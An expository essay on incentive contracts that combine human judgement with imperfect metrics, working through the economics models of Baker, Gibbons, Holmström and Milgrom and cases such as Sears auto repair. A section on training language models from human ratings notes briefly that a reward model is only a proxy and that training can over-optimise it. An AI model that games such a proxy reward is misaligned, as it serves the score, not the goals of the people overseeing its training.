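# Whether human judgement keeps its incentive force when an imperfect automated metric is available

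## What it means for a judgement to create an incentive

Employers often reward the same work based on both a number from a machine or ledger and the opinion of someone who has looked at the work. AI developers do something similar when they train a model partly on human ratings and partly on scores that a program computes. The number and the opinion affect each other, but the direction of the effect is not obvious.

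Suppose a machinist makes valves, and a counter on her machine records each one she finishes. Only her supervisor can tell whether the valves are good and will still seal in five years, because he knows the trade and has handled them. The firm pays her 50 cents a valve and promises another $400 at the end of the month if the supervisor rates her work good.

The count is a metric, a measure that a fixed rule produces and others can verify. The supervisor's rating is a judgement, a person's assessment that no court or program can check. Economists usually call a metric an "objective measure" and a judgement a "subjective measure". The machinist is the agent, and the supervisor is the evaluator.

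The incentive force of the judgement is how much the machinist's reward changes when her work is judged to be better. Here, moving from "poor" to "good" is worth $400. If extra care raises her chance of a good rating from 50% to 75%, that care is worth $100 a month to her, and she has a reason to take it if she would make the extra effort for less than that. A generous supervisor who rates everybody good costs the firm $400 a head but creates no force, because a careless machinist gets the same pay. Force also doesn't guarantee that the judgement is right. If the supervisor overrates shiny valves, machinists have a reason to make their valves shiny.

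### Noise and distortion

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) distinguishes two flaws in a metric, noise and distortion. Noise is random error unrelated to what the agent does, as when a counter occasionally skips. It makes pay depend on luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise true value. For example, even an accurate counter can reward a machinist for rushing.

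Sears, the American department-store chain, is the standard example of a metric with almost no noise and a great deal of distortion. It ran some 70 car-repair centres in California and, according to *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993), paid its mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The till records these repairs almost perfectly. But most customers cannot tell whether a car needs new springs, so a mechanic can raise profits either by doing more useful work or by selling people parts they don't need.

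California's Department of Consumer Affairs sent undercover agents to Sears auto repair shops, mostly in cars with worn brake pads and nothing else wrong. The department said the shops overcharged in 35 of the 38 tests in the first phase, and by an average of $223 across the investigation (*State to Seek to Lift Auto Repair License of Sears*, Los Angeles Times, 1992). One shop replaced a set of rear springs that had 18 miles on them. Complaints against Sears had risen by half in three years, and the department said the rise coincided with the company's move to cut hourly wages and pay commissions.

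These were the state's allegations, and Sears denied wrongdoing throughout. Employees in the Los Angeles Times' *Sears Offered Prizes, Trips* also described sales quotas, and contests between shops to sell the most springs or brake calipers. An industry consultant quoted there said that most repair businesses pay commissions, and that abuse can creep in when quotas and prizes are added. So we can't tell from this case how much overselling the commission alone would have produced. But the commission, quotas and contests were all based on sales, regardless of whether the car needed the part. When Sears settled, it agreed to hand out up to $46.6 million in coupons, and the company's own figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Sears to Repair Image With $46 Million in Coupons* (1992) imply that the scandal was costing it $700,000 a day in lost repair sales.

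A small model from Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, shows why a better till would not have helped. Let an agent divide effort between two tasks. One unit of effort on each task adds f₁ and f₂ to the firm's true value, and g₁ and g₂ to the metric. If the agent does not mind risk, and the cost of effort on each task rises with the square of that effort (and is independent of the other task), the best bonus rate on the metric is

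b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²).

Needed repairs are task 1 and unneeded repairs are task 2. The till counts both equally, so g₁ = g₂ = 1. If a needed repair is worth 1 to the firm and an unneeded one is worth nothing, the best commission rate is one half, and even then the mechanic puts as much effort into useless selling as into useful work. If an unneeded repair does as much harm to the firm's name as a needed one does good (f₂ = −1), the best rate is zero, meaning no commission. The formula does not include the variance of the noise.

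Two other companies from the same literature fit the pattern, each with a complication. Dun & Bradstreet sold credit reports on businesses, and its salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Customers sued and, according to Baker and colleagues' summary, alleged that salespeople had overstated customers' use of the service to sell them more. The Los Angeles Times' *Dun & Bradstreet Stock Falls* relayed a report that the disputed charges might run into the millions. An earlier Los Angeles Times item (1988) traced a postal inspectors' investigation to a suit by one of the company's sales representatives. The company denied the representative's allegations.

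At H.J. Heinz, the food company, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and up to 40% of an employee's annual pay depended on profit goals. *Cooked Books* (Treadway, 1983), a speech by James Treadway, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how divisions asked advertising agencies to bill them early for the next year's services and held back or redated shipments. These tricks made the current year look worse, but they helped the divisions because headquarters set each goal by adding a percentage to the last result. In Treadway's illustration, a division that earned $24 million against a goal of $20 million benefited from reporting only $20 million. It kept $4 million for hard times and faced a goal of $23 million the next year instead of about $28 million. The company's audit committee found no evidence that anyone had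 sought or gained a direct personal profit, which suggests that the managers cared about the target itself as well as the bonus.

Gibbons argues that a metric should be chosen for the actions it induces, not for how closely it has tracked true value in the past. In his words, "alignment is more important than noise." A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together simply because the business cycle affects both, even though earnings reflect only short-run actions and the share price reflects long-run ones as well. Managers who are paid on earnings will then neglect the long run.

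### Explicit and implicit contracts

Many firms respond to a distorted metric by adding a judgement to it. The usual reason is that it is hard to specify every aspect of a job in a contract (Prendergast 1999). Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker famous for its piece rates, pays about half of a worker's earnings in a typical year as a bonus based on management's assessment of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. Firms still need judgement even when they can measure performance precisely. Gibbons gives the example of Citicorp, which could value every currency trader's positions at the end of each day but still based part of the bonus on what its salespeople thought of the timing and terms of the trader's deals.

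The machinist's 50 cents a valve is an explicit contract, which ties pay to a metric and which a court can enforce. Her $400 bonus is an implicit contract. If the supervisor privately thinks her work was good but the firm says it was poor, no judge can establish otherwise. The firm keeps its word only because machinists who expect to be cheated stop taking care. Each month it weighs the $400 it could save by lying against everything it would lose later. Baker and colleagues conclude that a bonus is credible only up to a limit, above which the firm does better by breaking its promise. A rational worker will discount any promise larger than that.

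### Training a language model on human ratings

Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots) have a similar difficulty, because nobody can write down a rule for a helpful answer. But people can say which of two answers they prefer, and this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from such comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early and influential case, OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked answers that the model produced (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A second model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. A reward model gives every answer a number, and only the gap between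 two numbers matters. Under the standard formula, a rater is equally likely to choose either answer if the gap is zero, and picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and about 88% if it is 2.

The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels, so the contractors' judgement reached the model here only through the reward model. The score is a metric that imitates a judgement, and Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automated evaluation metrics do the same job and repeat each other's mistakes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human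 Feedback*, calls the reward signal a proxy at best and says training can optimise for it too much. He also says the method is now only one part of a longer process that includes rewards for results a program can verify. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

### Three ways of losing force

If the machinist takes more care and her valves get better but her pay hardly moves, the judgement has little incentive force. A fall in that force is called crowding out when the metric causes it. This can happen through the promise, the weight or the evaluator.

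She may not believe the promise. If she thinks it even odds that the firm will pay, a $400 bonus has the force of a $200 one. A metric can feed the doubt, because a firm with a good count to pay on has a comfortable fallback (what it can still earn after breaking its word). This loss, alone of the three, needs an employer who could break a promise. Nobody promises a language model anything in training: code computes the reward and the algorithm applies it, whatever the model might or might not expect. The theory that Baker and colleagues built is about an employer's temptation to keep the money, so their result about crowding out does not carry over to a training run just because a training run also combines judgements with metrics. (The contractors who do the rating are another matter. They work for pay, and a company could certainly break a promise to them.)

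The firm may instead keep its word but give the judgement too little weight. Stated percentages are a poor guide to this. Suppose the firm replaces the bonus with a score out of 100, half for the count and half for the rating. In practice, the count earns anything from 10 to 50 points, while the supervisor gives between 40 and 44. Going from the lowest rating to the highest then adds 4 points to an employee's score, while going from the lowest count to the highest adds 40. The rating's effective weight, meaning the share of the differences in the combined score that it produces, is about one eleventh on those ranges. A developer who adds a reward model's score to an automated check can make the same error. The harm is worse where care and speed compete for the same hours, which Gibbons's formula assumes they don't. Prendergast describes how people then move their effort towards whatever the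 contract pays for directly.

The supervisor may also stop judging independently. Suppose he can see the monthly count while he fills in the form, and he drifts into rating fast workers good and slow workers poor. Extra care then earns the machinist nothing, even though the firm pays every bonus and the bonus is large, because the rating only repeats the count. This problem requires a human evaluator, and it could also affect a rater who sees an automated score before comparing two answers. The reward model would then learn to reproduce that score from the rater's choices.

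The right remedy depends on this distinction. Doubling the bonus to $800 helps if the weight was too small, but does nothing for quality if the supervisor is copying the count. If the machinist doubts the promise, doubling the bonus may make things worse, since the firm now saves $800 by breaking its promise.

Incentive force is about what the machinist's reward depends on, not what she wants. It is therefore separate from the psychological claim, also called "crowding out", that pay reduces intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake. She could take great pride in her valves when her bonus has no incentive force, or be bored by the work when it has plenty. Baker and colleagues do not need the psychological claim to explain Sears, Heinz or Dun & Bradstreet. They blame pay based on an inappropriate measure, and explicitly not pay for performance "per se".

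## How reward should be divided between judgement and metric when promises are kept

Suppose the firm always pays what it promises, so the machinist knows her $400 will arrive. The firm still has to decide how much of her pay should depend on the supervisor's opinion and how much on the counter. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that a vague opinion is usually still useful when an exact count is available.

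### Why a noisy judgement still deserves some weight

In Holmström's model, a firm cannot see how hard an agent works, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. If the firm pays for the result, the agent's pay also depends partly on luck. Holmström proved that adding a second signal that both sides can see, such as a supervisor's opinion, to the contract can make both better off if and only if the signal contains information about effort that the result doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

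The signal can be very noisy and still pass this test. Suppose the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the counter's. If the firm puts a small weight on his rating, the machinist's incentive grows in proportion to the weight, but the extra variance in her pay grows with its square. A weight of 0.01 on a rating with a variance of 4 adds 0.01 to the incentive and only 0.0004 to the variance. So a small enough weight is always worth using. According to Holmström, "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both parties.

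A signal can also help without measuring effort. Holmström describes a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If someone can tell that the failed part was outside his control, the best contract pays him more for the same running time. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that a bad batch of steel slowed everybody down can improve the machinist's contract, even if he doesn't know how hard she worked.

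Some judgements that look useful fail the test. Suppose the supervisor bases his rating on a glance at the count and his mood that day. His ratings rise with effort because the count does, but anyone who already has the count learns nothing more about effort from them, so the best weight on them is zero. Holmström (2016) gives a parallel from insurance in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. If a householder's precautions affect only whether a burglar gets in, and not how much damage he does, then once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss gives no further information about the precautions. Under the best policy, the householder pays a fixed amount towards any burglary and the insurer covers the rest.

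*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says economists believe the principle to be the most robust result in this literature. It adds that several researchers have assessed chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out. The principle is a weak basis for such assessments because it assumes that a signal costs nothing to collect and use and, as Holmström points out, does not tell us how valuable the signal is. He also warns that the principle can fail if the firm limits itself to simple contracts, such as those in which pay rises in a straight line with each measure. We need a more specific model to find out how much weight a judgement deserves.

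### One task and two measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) uses a model with linear pay that can be solved exactly. Let e be the machinist's effort, with each unit worth 1 to the firm. The count and the judgement each equal e plus an independent random error, with variance 1 for the count and 4 for the judgement. Her pay is a fixed wage, plus a times the judgement, plus b times the count. With the parameters for effort cost and risk aversion both set to 1, effort costs her e²/2 and the risk in her pay costs her half its variance.

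She stops adding effort when the next unit would cost her as much as it earns, which happens at e = a + b. Her effort therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights, and the firm can look for the split that reaches a given sum with the least risk. The variance of her pay is 4a² + b². Shifting a sliver of weight from the count to the judgement changes the variance at a rate of 8a − 2b, so the firm should stop shifting when b = 4a. For any two variances the rule is

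a / b = (1/σ²_judgement) / (1/σ²_metric).

Statisticians call 1/variance the precision of a measure, so the two weights stand in the ratio of the precisions. (If one measure responds more strongly to effort than the other, multiply each precision by that response.)

It remains to find the sum. At the best split, the variance of her pay is 0.8(a + b)². What the firm and the machinist gain together, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk, is

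(a + b) − (a + b)²/2 − 0.4(a + b)².

This is largest when a + b = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The judgement gets 0.11 and the count gets 0.44.

If the firm had only the supervisor's judgement, the same calculation would give it a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. Adding the metric cuts the judgement's incentive force almost in half, to 0.11, because the firm now has a better source of the same information. This is crowding out by definition, but it is harmless here because the total incentive rises from 0.20 to 0.56, the machinist works almost three times as hard, and the joint gain rises from 0.10 to 0.28.

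For other numbers, write p for precision, r for risk aversion and c for the cost of effort. The best weight on the judgement is then

a = p_judgement / (p_judgement + p_metric + rc).

The weight shrinks as the count gets more precise, but it reaches zero only when the count is perfect.

### A metric that misses half the job

So far, the count and the judgement have been assumed to measure the same thing. In the second case, the machinist's work is split into speed and care, each worth 1 per unit of effort and each with its own cost of half the effort squared. The count measures only speed, while the supervisor judges the sum of the two. The variances stay at 1 and 4. The table compares the best contracts in the two cases, and its last column gives the joint gain as a share of what the firm could get if it saw effort directly.

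| Contract | Weight on judgement | Weight on metric | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, judgement only | 0.20 | none | 20% |
| One task, metric only | none | 0.50 | 50% |
| One task, both | 0.11 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Two tasks, judgement only | 0.33 | none | 33% |
| Two tasks, metric only | none | 0.50 | 25% |
| Two tasks, both | 0.27 | 0.36 | 45% |

Adding the judgement to the metric gains the firm 6 percentage points with one task and 20 with two. With two tasks, adding the metric also reduces the weight on the judgement much less, from 0.33 to 0.27. If the firm could keep just one measure, it should now keep the judgement, even though its noise has four times the variance of the metric's.

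Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, explains results like these using a formula that Feltham and Xie published in 1994. With a single measure, the best bonus rate is

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂² + rσ²),

where f₁ and f₂ are again what the tasks add to true value and g₁ and g₂ what they add to the measure. This is Gibbons's formula with a term for noise. The share of the possible gain is then the product of two fractions. One is the measure's congruity, or how well its mix of tasks matches the mix that creates value. The other falls as noise rises. For the count these are ½ and ½, which gives 25%. For the judgement they are 1 and ⅓, which gives 33%. A flawless counter would raise the count's second fraction to 1, but the firm would still get only half of the possible gain from it.

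Congruity as calculated here assumes that the tasks don't affect each other. In one of Budde's examples, only one task has value, but doing the other makes the valuable one easier. If the agent dislikes risk enough, a measure that counts both tasks beats one that counts only the valuable task, even though the noise in the combined measure has twice the variance. So a firm can't judge how distorted a metric is just from what the metric counts.

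If the machinist did not mind risk, noise would do no harm and only distortion would matter. *Distorted performance measurement and relational contracts* (Budde, 2006) analyses this case for a firm whose judgement tracks true value exactly. If the firm pays 60% of true value through the judgement, the best rate on the metric is 40% of what it would be if the metric were used alone. The best contract overall bases all of the reward on the judgement. A distorted metric is therefore useful alongside an undistorted judgement either because the judgement is noisy and workers dislike risk, or because workers would not believe a promise to pay that much through judgement.

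A firm with enough metrics might not need the judgement. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, shows that several metrics can together reproduce true value even if each is distorted. A formula that pays on all of them then gives an agent who doesn't mind risk exactly the right incentives. But he doubts that firms could write them all into an enforceable contract, because many come from surveys of customers or employees. Leaving out even one can bring the distortion back.

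### Why weak pay on the metric can be best

The analysis so far assumes that working on speed doesn't make it harder to take care, but time spent on speed often leaves less time for care. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers would spend some time on these without being paid to if their pay didn't depend on the scores.

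Suppose nobody can measure the second task at all. In a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best rate on the metric is

b = (v₁ − kv₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²)).

Here v₁ is the value of the measured task, v₂ is the value of the unmeasured one, and k is how much a unit of effort on one task adds to the cost of the next unit on the other. If r, σ², v₁ and v₂ are all 1, the best rate is 0.50 when the tasks don't compete (k = 0) and 0.29 when k = ½. If v₂ is 2 instead and k is ½, the best rate is zero. A more accurate test wouldn't help then, because the numerator is zero and the noise appears only in the denominator.

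Holmström and Milgrom prove a more extreme result about home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail or gives helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without that attention, that the contractor cares only about his total hours and not how he divides them, and that he will work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. If the homeowner offers him anything extra for finishing on time, he moves all his hours to speed and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed wage he has no reason to favour speed, so he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if he doesn't mind risk.

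This explains why such contracts rarely reward timely completion, but only if the contractor is perfectly indifferent between tasks. A contractor with some pride in his work might still do a decent job when offered a small bonus for speed. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a plausible alternative explanation, that homeowners often change their designs halfway through, which would nullify a clause about timely completion.

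A judgement of care gives the firm another option. Holmström's lecture describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. The firm can pay for it directly, however bad the measure, or pay less for whatever competes with it. When the agent is dividing hours between two essential tasks, both must pay the same rate, or one of them gets no time. Suppose the count is perfect and the supervisor judges only care, again with a variance of 4. If each unit of well-divided effort is worth 1, the best common rate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. In a job with only the counted task, the best rate on the same count would be 1. So the firm has to pay less on a perfect metric because its judgement of the other task is poor. A firm that wants to pay more for output should first improve its supervision of quality.

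Some patterns in real pay fit this theory. Holmström and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Strongly rewarding this month's sales would be riskier with a hired manager, who, unlike a franchisee, doesn't own the restaurant's long-run value and so wouldn't suffer from running it down. In the electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople where they found individual sales hard to measure. These comparisons are between existing arrangements, which the firms may have chosen for other reasons.

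### Stated weight and effective weight

The weights in these models multiply the raw measures. Employers more often state percentages. We can calculate effective weights from these if we know how much each part of the score varies. Suppose a firm scores its staff 60% on judgement and 40% on a metric. The judgement ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points (roughly, how far a typical rating is from the average), the metric has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated.

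The judgement then adds (0.6 × 0.3)² = 0.0324 to the variance of the total score, and the metric adds (0.4 × 1.5)² = 0.36. The judgement's effective weight is 0.0324/0.3924, or about 8%. This calculation is more reliable than using the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because one unusual employee can widen that gap.

The judgement's effective weight is harder to interpret when the ratings and the metric are correlated. If the correlation were 0.5 and we split their shared variance equally, the judgement's effective weight would double to 17%. But if they are correlated because supervisors copy the metric, the judgement adds less independent information despite its higher effective weight.

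A firm could divide each measure by its standard deviation before applying the percentages, which would raise the judgement's effective weight to 69% if the measures are uncorrelated. But if the small differences between ratings are mostly error, this magnifies the error too, and pay depends more on luck.

Effective weight is also only a clue to incentive force. It describes the differences between people's scores, while incentive force is how much one person's reward would change if her work changed. Ten machinists might all take great care because they know their supervisor would mark a careless worker down from 4 to 2. All ten get a 4, so the ratings don't vary and their effective weight is zero. But with a stated weight of 60%, a careless month would lower a machinist's score by 1.2 points. The records would look the same if the supervisor gave everybody a 4 regardless of their work,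 but then the ratings would have no incentive force.

Conversely, ratings can have a large effective weight without rewarding anyone for better work, if they vary widely only because some supervisors are strict and others are generous. In the one-task model above, identical machinists would all choose the same effort, so every difference in their pay would come from noise. To measure incentive force, the firm has to see how ratings respond when the work changes, for instance by slipping valves with known faults into a batch.

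### Compressed ratings in schools

American school systems have argued for years about the stated weights of judgement and metric in teacher evaluations. Many combine classroom observations, which are judgements, with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has raised students' test results. The Shanker Institute's *The Details Matter In Teacher Evaluations* reports that some supporters of test-based accountability thought evaluations were meaningful only if test-based measures made up a substantial part of them, while sceptics thought these measures should play little or no role. According to Education Week (2017), states and districts often set the weights somewhat arbitrarily. For example, they might reduce the weight on test scores to 35% or 20% if 50% seemed too high.

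How much such a change matters depends on how much the ratings vary. Suppose again, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 0.3 for the ratings and 1.5 for the test scores. When test scores have a weight of 50%, the judgement produces about 4% of the variance in teachers' total scores. It produces 12% when the weight on test scores falls to 35%, and 39% when it falls to 20%, although the judgement's stated weight is then 80%.

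Ratings in schools tend to bunch together. *Revisiting the Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) collected teachers' performance ratings from 24 states that had adopted major reforms to their evaluation systems. In the vast majority of these states, evaluators rated less than 1% of teachers Unsatisfactory. Nearly all the teachers may have been doing well, but in one urban district the ratings were more alike than the evaluators' own opinions. Evaluators surveyed there thought that more than three times as many of their teachers were below Proficient as they had rated that way. A teacher could therefore get noticeably worse in the principal's opinion without getting a different rating, and giving ratings a larger stated weight would not change that.

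The bunching was stronger in some states than in others. The share of teachers rated below Proficient ranged from 0.7% to 28.7%, and the share rated above it from 6% to 62%. Teaching quality seems unlikely to differ that much between states.

Steinberg and Kraft (2017), in *The Sensitivity of Teacher Performance Ratings to the Design of Teacher Evaluation*, show that scoring rules alone can change teachers' ratings. Using data from the Measures of Effective Teaching study, they simulated final ratings under different weights and different cut-offs between categories. Both had a large influence on the ratings and on the share of teachers rated proficient. Education Week reports that teachers with similar scores for observation, value-added and student surveys could get significantly different ratings in different places. Because the study was a simulation, it did not measure how teachers would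 respond to the rules.

The cut-offs also affect incentive force directly. Suppose a teacher needs a total of 3.0 to be rated Proficient, observations count for half, and only the category has consequences. Improving her observation score by one point adds 0.5 to her total. If she is at 2.6, she becomes Proficient. If she is at 2.0, or already at 3.2 with the next cut-off at 4.0, the same improvement doesn't change her category. Holmström's lecture describes a similar problem with monthly sales targets: a salesperson who is far below the target near the end of the month, or already past it, may push sales into the next month. A bonus that pays the same amount for every sale avoids this.

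## How a good metric can make a promised bonus worthless

So far we have assumed that the machinist is sure to get her $400 for good work. Baker and colleagues drop that assumption and work out how large a bonus the firm can credibly promise when it also has a metric. In the published version of 1994, they find that a good enough metric can make a promised bonus worthless, even one that would have produced the best possible effort without the metric. In other cases in their model, a metric lets the firm credibly promise a larger bonus.

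The model combines two earlier ones. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on something other than the employer's objective generally fails to produce the best effort, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed that an employer's reputation inside the firm, rather than in the wider labour market, can sustain an implicit contract.

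### Effort, value and the metric

Each year the machinist chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1. Her work is valuable (y = 1) with probability a and worthless (y = 0) otherwise. She and the firm both see which it is, but neither can prove it in court. The metric p, which a court can check, equals 1 with probability μa and 0 otherwise.

μ is how strongly the metric responds to effort. It changes from year to year depending on, say, which valves customers order. In a year of ordinary valves, μ is close to 1, and effort raises the metric and true value equally. In a year of intricate valves, μ is close to 0, and careful work creates value but barely raises the count. In a year of simple valves, μ is well above 1, and a little effort raises the count a lot while adding little value.

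The machinist sees μ before she chooses her effort, but the firm doesn't. μ has mean 1 and variance v. Because she can adjust her effort to μ, v measures distortion. Variation she couldn't foresee would only be noise, which wouldn't matter to her because she doesn't mind risk in this model.

Her pay has three parts: a salary, an enforceable bonus β if p = 1, and a promised bonus b if y = 1. Effort costs her γa², where γ is a constant. If she trusts the firm, she chooses a to maximise ab + μaβ − γa², which gives

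a = (b + μβ) / (2γ).

The best effort for the firm and the machinist together maximises a − γa², so it equals 1/(2γ). A promised bonus of b = 1, with no bonus on the metric, would produce this effort every year, whatever the value of μ.

### Paying on the metric alone

If the firm pays only on the metric, effort is μβ/(2γ), which averages β/(2γ). Its average cost is β²(1 + v)/(4γ), because the average of μ² is 1 + v. The firm sets the salary just high enough to match w, what the machinist could get elsewhere, and keeps the rest of the gain. Its expected profit is therefore

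β/(2γ) − β²(1 + v)/(4γ) − w.

The profit is largest at β* = 1/(1 + v), where it equals 1/(4γ(1 + v)) − w. The firm should therefore tie less pay to a more distorted metric.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with γ = 3 and w = 0.02, in units of the value of a successful year's work. With a perfect metric (v = 0), the firm would earn 0.063 a year. With v = 1, the best rate is one half and the firm earns only 0.022. If the firm paid the full rate of 1 on this metric, the worker would work far too hard when the count was easy to raise and far too little when it was hard. On average, the cost of her effort would equal the value it produced.

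### Paying on a promise alone

Suppose the firm has no metric and promises a bonus b for valuable work. If the worker believes the promise, the firm's expected profit is b(2 − b)/(4γ) − w.

At the end of a successful year, the firm can save b by claiming that the work was poor. She will then never trust it again. Without a believable bonus she would make no effort, so the firm couldn't profitably employ her and would earn nothing from then on. If its discount rate is r, a profit of 1 every year, starting next year, is worth 1/r today. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if

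yearly profit ≥ rb.

The relationship doesn't have to last forever. A firm that discounts the future at 2.6% a year, and sees a 5% chance each year that the relationship will end anyway, behaves like one with r = 8%. The firm could also hire a new machinist every year, as long as each one learns how the firm treated those before her.

With the paper's parameters, a firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the ideal bonus of 1. The largest bonus it can credibly promise falls to 0.89 at 7% and 0.69 at 8%, and at 10% it can't credibly promise any bonus.

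Small promises can fail too. At 8%, the credible bonuses run from about 0.35 to 0.69. A promised bonus of 0.2 would be cheap to pay, but it would produce so little effort that the firm would earn almost nothing after matching her outside wage, so it would have almost nothing to lose by breaking the promise.

### When the metric gives the firm a profitable fallback

Giving this firm a metric changes two things. While it keeps its promises, it can use the metric to supply some of the incentive that the promised bonus leaves out. For any b, the best rate on the metric is

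β** = (1 − b) / (1 + v).

This is the metric-only rate, scaled down to the part of the job that remains.

The metric also changes what happens after a broken promise. The machinist no longer believes in discretionary bonuses, but she might still accept pay based on the metric, since a court would enforce it. If that contract is profitable, the firm doesn't lose all its profit by cheating. It loses only the difference between what it earned with both bonuses and what it can earn with the metric alone. This difference is

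(v / (1 + v)) × b(2 − b) / (4γ).

Without the metric, the whole gain from the promise was b(2 − b)/(4γ), before subtracting w. The metric can replace all of this gain except the fraction v/(1 + v). When v = 1, that fraction is one half, so the firm would lose only half of the gain by withholding the bonus, but it is as tempted as before to withhold it.

The firm keeps its word if the difference is at least rb. Dividing both sides by b and rearranging gives the largest credible bonus,

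b** = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v.

If the formula gives a number below 0, no promise is credible. If it gives a number above 1, the firm can promise the ideal bonus of 1. The table shows the results of these formulas at a discount rate of 8%. The profits are calculated from the model, and Baker and colleagues do not report them.

| Distortion of the metric (v) | Promised bonus | Rate on the metric | Yearly profit |
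|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.69 | none | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.036 |
| 12/13 (about 0.92) | 0 | 0.52 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.058 |

For every v up to 12/13, the machinist believes no promise, so the judgement has no incentive force. This doesn't matter if the metric is nearly perfect, because the firm can then do without the judgement. But by the same arithmetic, a metric with v between about 0.10 and 2.4 leaves the firm with less profit than having no metric. The loss is largest at v = 12/13, where it is 58% of the firm's profit.

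Improving a metric can therefore be a mistake. If the firm reduces a metric's distortion from v = 2 to v = 1, its profit falls from 0.053 to 0.028, even if the improvement costs nothing. The metric becomes more useful on its own, but the promised bonus falls from 0.56 to 0.08.

Crowding out was harmless in the one-task model with noisy measures. Here the judgement is the better measure, and the firm ties a smaller bonus to it only because the machinist wouldn't believe a larger promise. At v = 1 the two bonuses add up to 0.54, less than the 0.69 she would have had from the judgement alone.

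The firm can't solve the problem by leaving the metric unused, because the machinist knows it could start using the metric after cheating her. It would have to make the metric permanently unavailable, for example by getting rid of the counter with no way to replace it. The firm bears the whole loss in this model, because it sets the salary so that she always ends up with exactly what she could get elsewhere.

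A more patient firm, with a discount rate of 5%, could promise the ideal bonus of 1 without a metric and earn 0.063 a year. Since it would already get the best possible effort, no metric could raise its profit. A metric with v below about 0.43 would make every promise worthless. At v = 0.4, for example, profit would fall to 0.040. If v were between 0.43 and 1.5, the firm could promise a bonus, but only one smaller than 1.

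The outside wage w no longer appears in the formula for b**. The firm has to match that wage after either keeping or breaking its promise, so the wage doesn't affect whether it keeps the promise. The wage matters a great deal to a firm without a metric. If w rose from 0.02 to 0.03, such a firm with a discount rate of 8% couldn't credibly promise any bonus.

### When the firm would close after breaking its promise

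With these parameters, pay based only on the metric stops being profitable when v reaches 19/6, or about 3.17. Above that point, the metric is so distorted that a firm with no other basis for pay would do better to close, so its fallback profit is zero, just as if it had no metric.

A small rate on such a metric still helps alongside the promised bonus. It supplies some of the missing incentive and gives the machinist little reason to exploit the distortion. It therefore raises the profit from an honest relationship without raising the profit from cheating. The firm then has more to lose by breaking its promise, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus.

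The credible bonus is now the largest b at which the full yearly profit, with both bonuses in use, is at least rb. Writing k for v/(1 + v), this is

b** = (B + √(B² + 4kC)) / (2k), where B = 2k − 4γr and C = 1 − k − 4γw,

again with an upper limit of 1. A less distorted metric means a smaller k and a larger bonus. The effect on the rate paid on the metric could go either way. The metric deserves a higher rate when it is less distorted, but the larger promised bonus leaves less for it to do.

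At a discount rate of 8%, the gain is small. The promised bonus is 0.69 without a metric, about 0.73 at v = 5, and 0.74 at v = 19/6. Profit rises by at most 6%, compared with the 58% that the firm could lose from a better metric. If v falls below 19/6, the metric-only contract becomes profitable and the credible bonus starts to shrink, though it stays above 0.69 until v falls to about 2.8.

When Baker and colleagues raise the discount rate to 9%, no promised bonus is credible without a metric, and for v above 19/6 no contract based only on the metric is profitable. The firm can still stay in business by using the metric and a promised bonus together.

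For example, suppose v = 5 and the firm promises a bonus of 0.46. Without the metric, it would earn 0.0390 a year, but it would need to earn 0.0414 for the promise to be worth keeping. Using the metric alone, it would lose 0.006 a year. If the firm adds a rate of 0.09 on the metric to the promised 0.46, its profit rises to 0.0431 and the promise becomes credible. It can then raise the promised bonus to 0.54, for a profit of 0.049.

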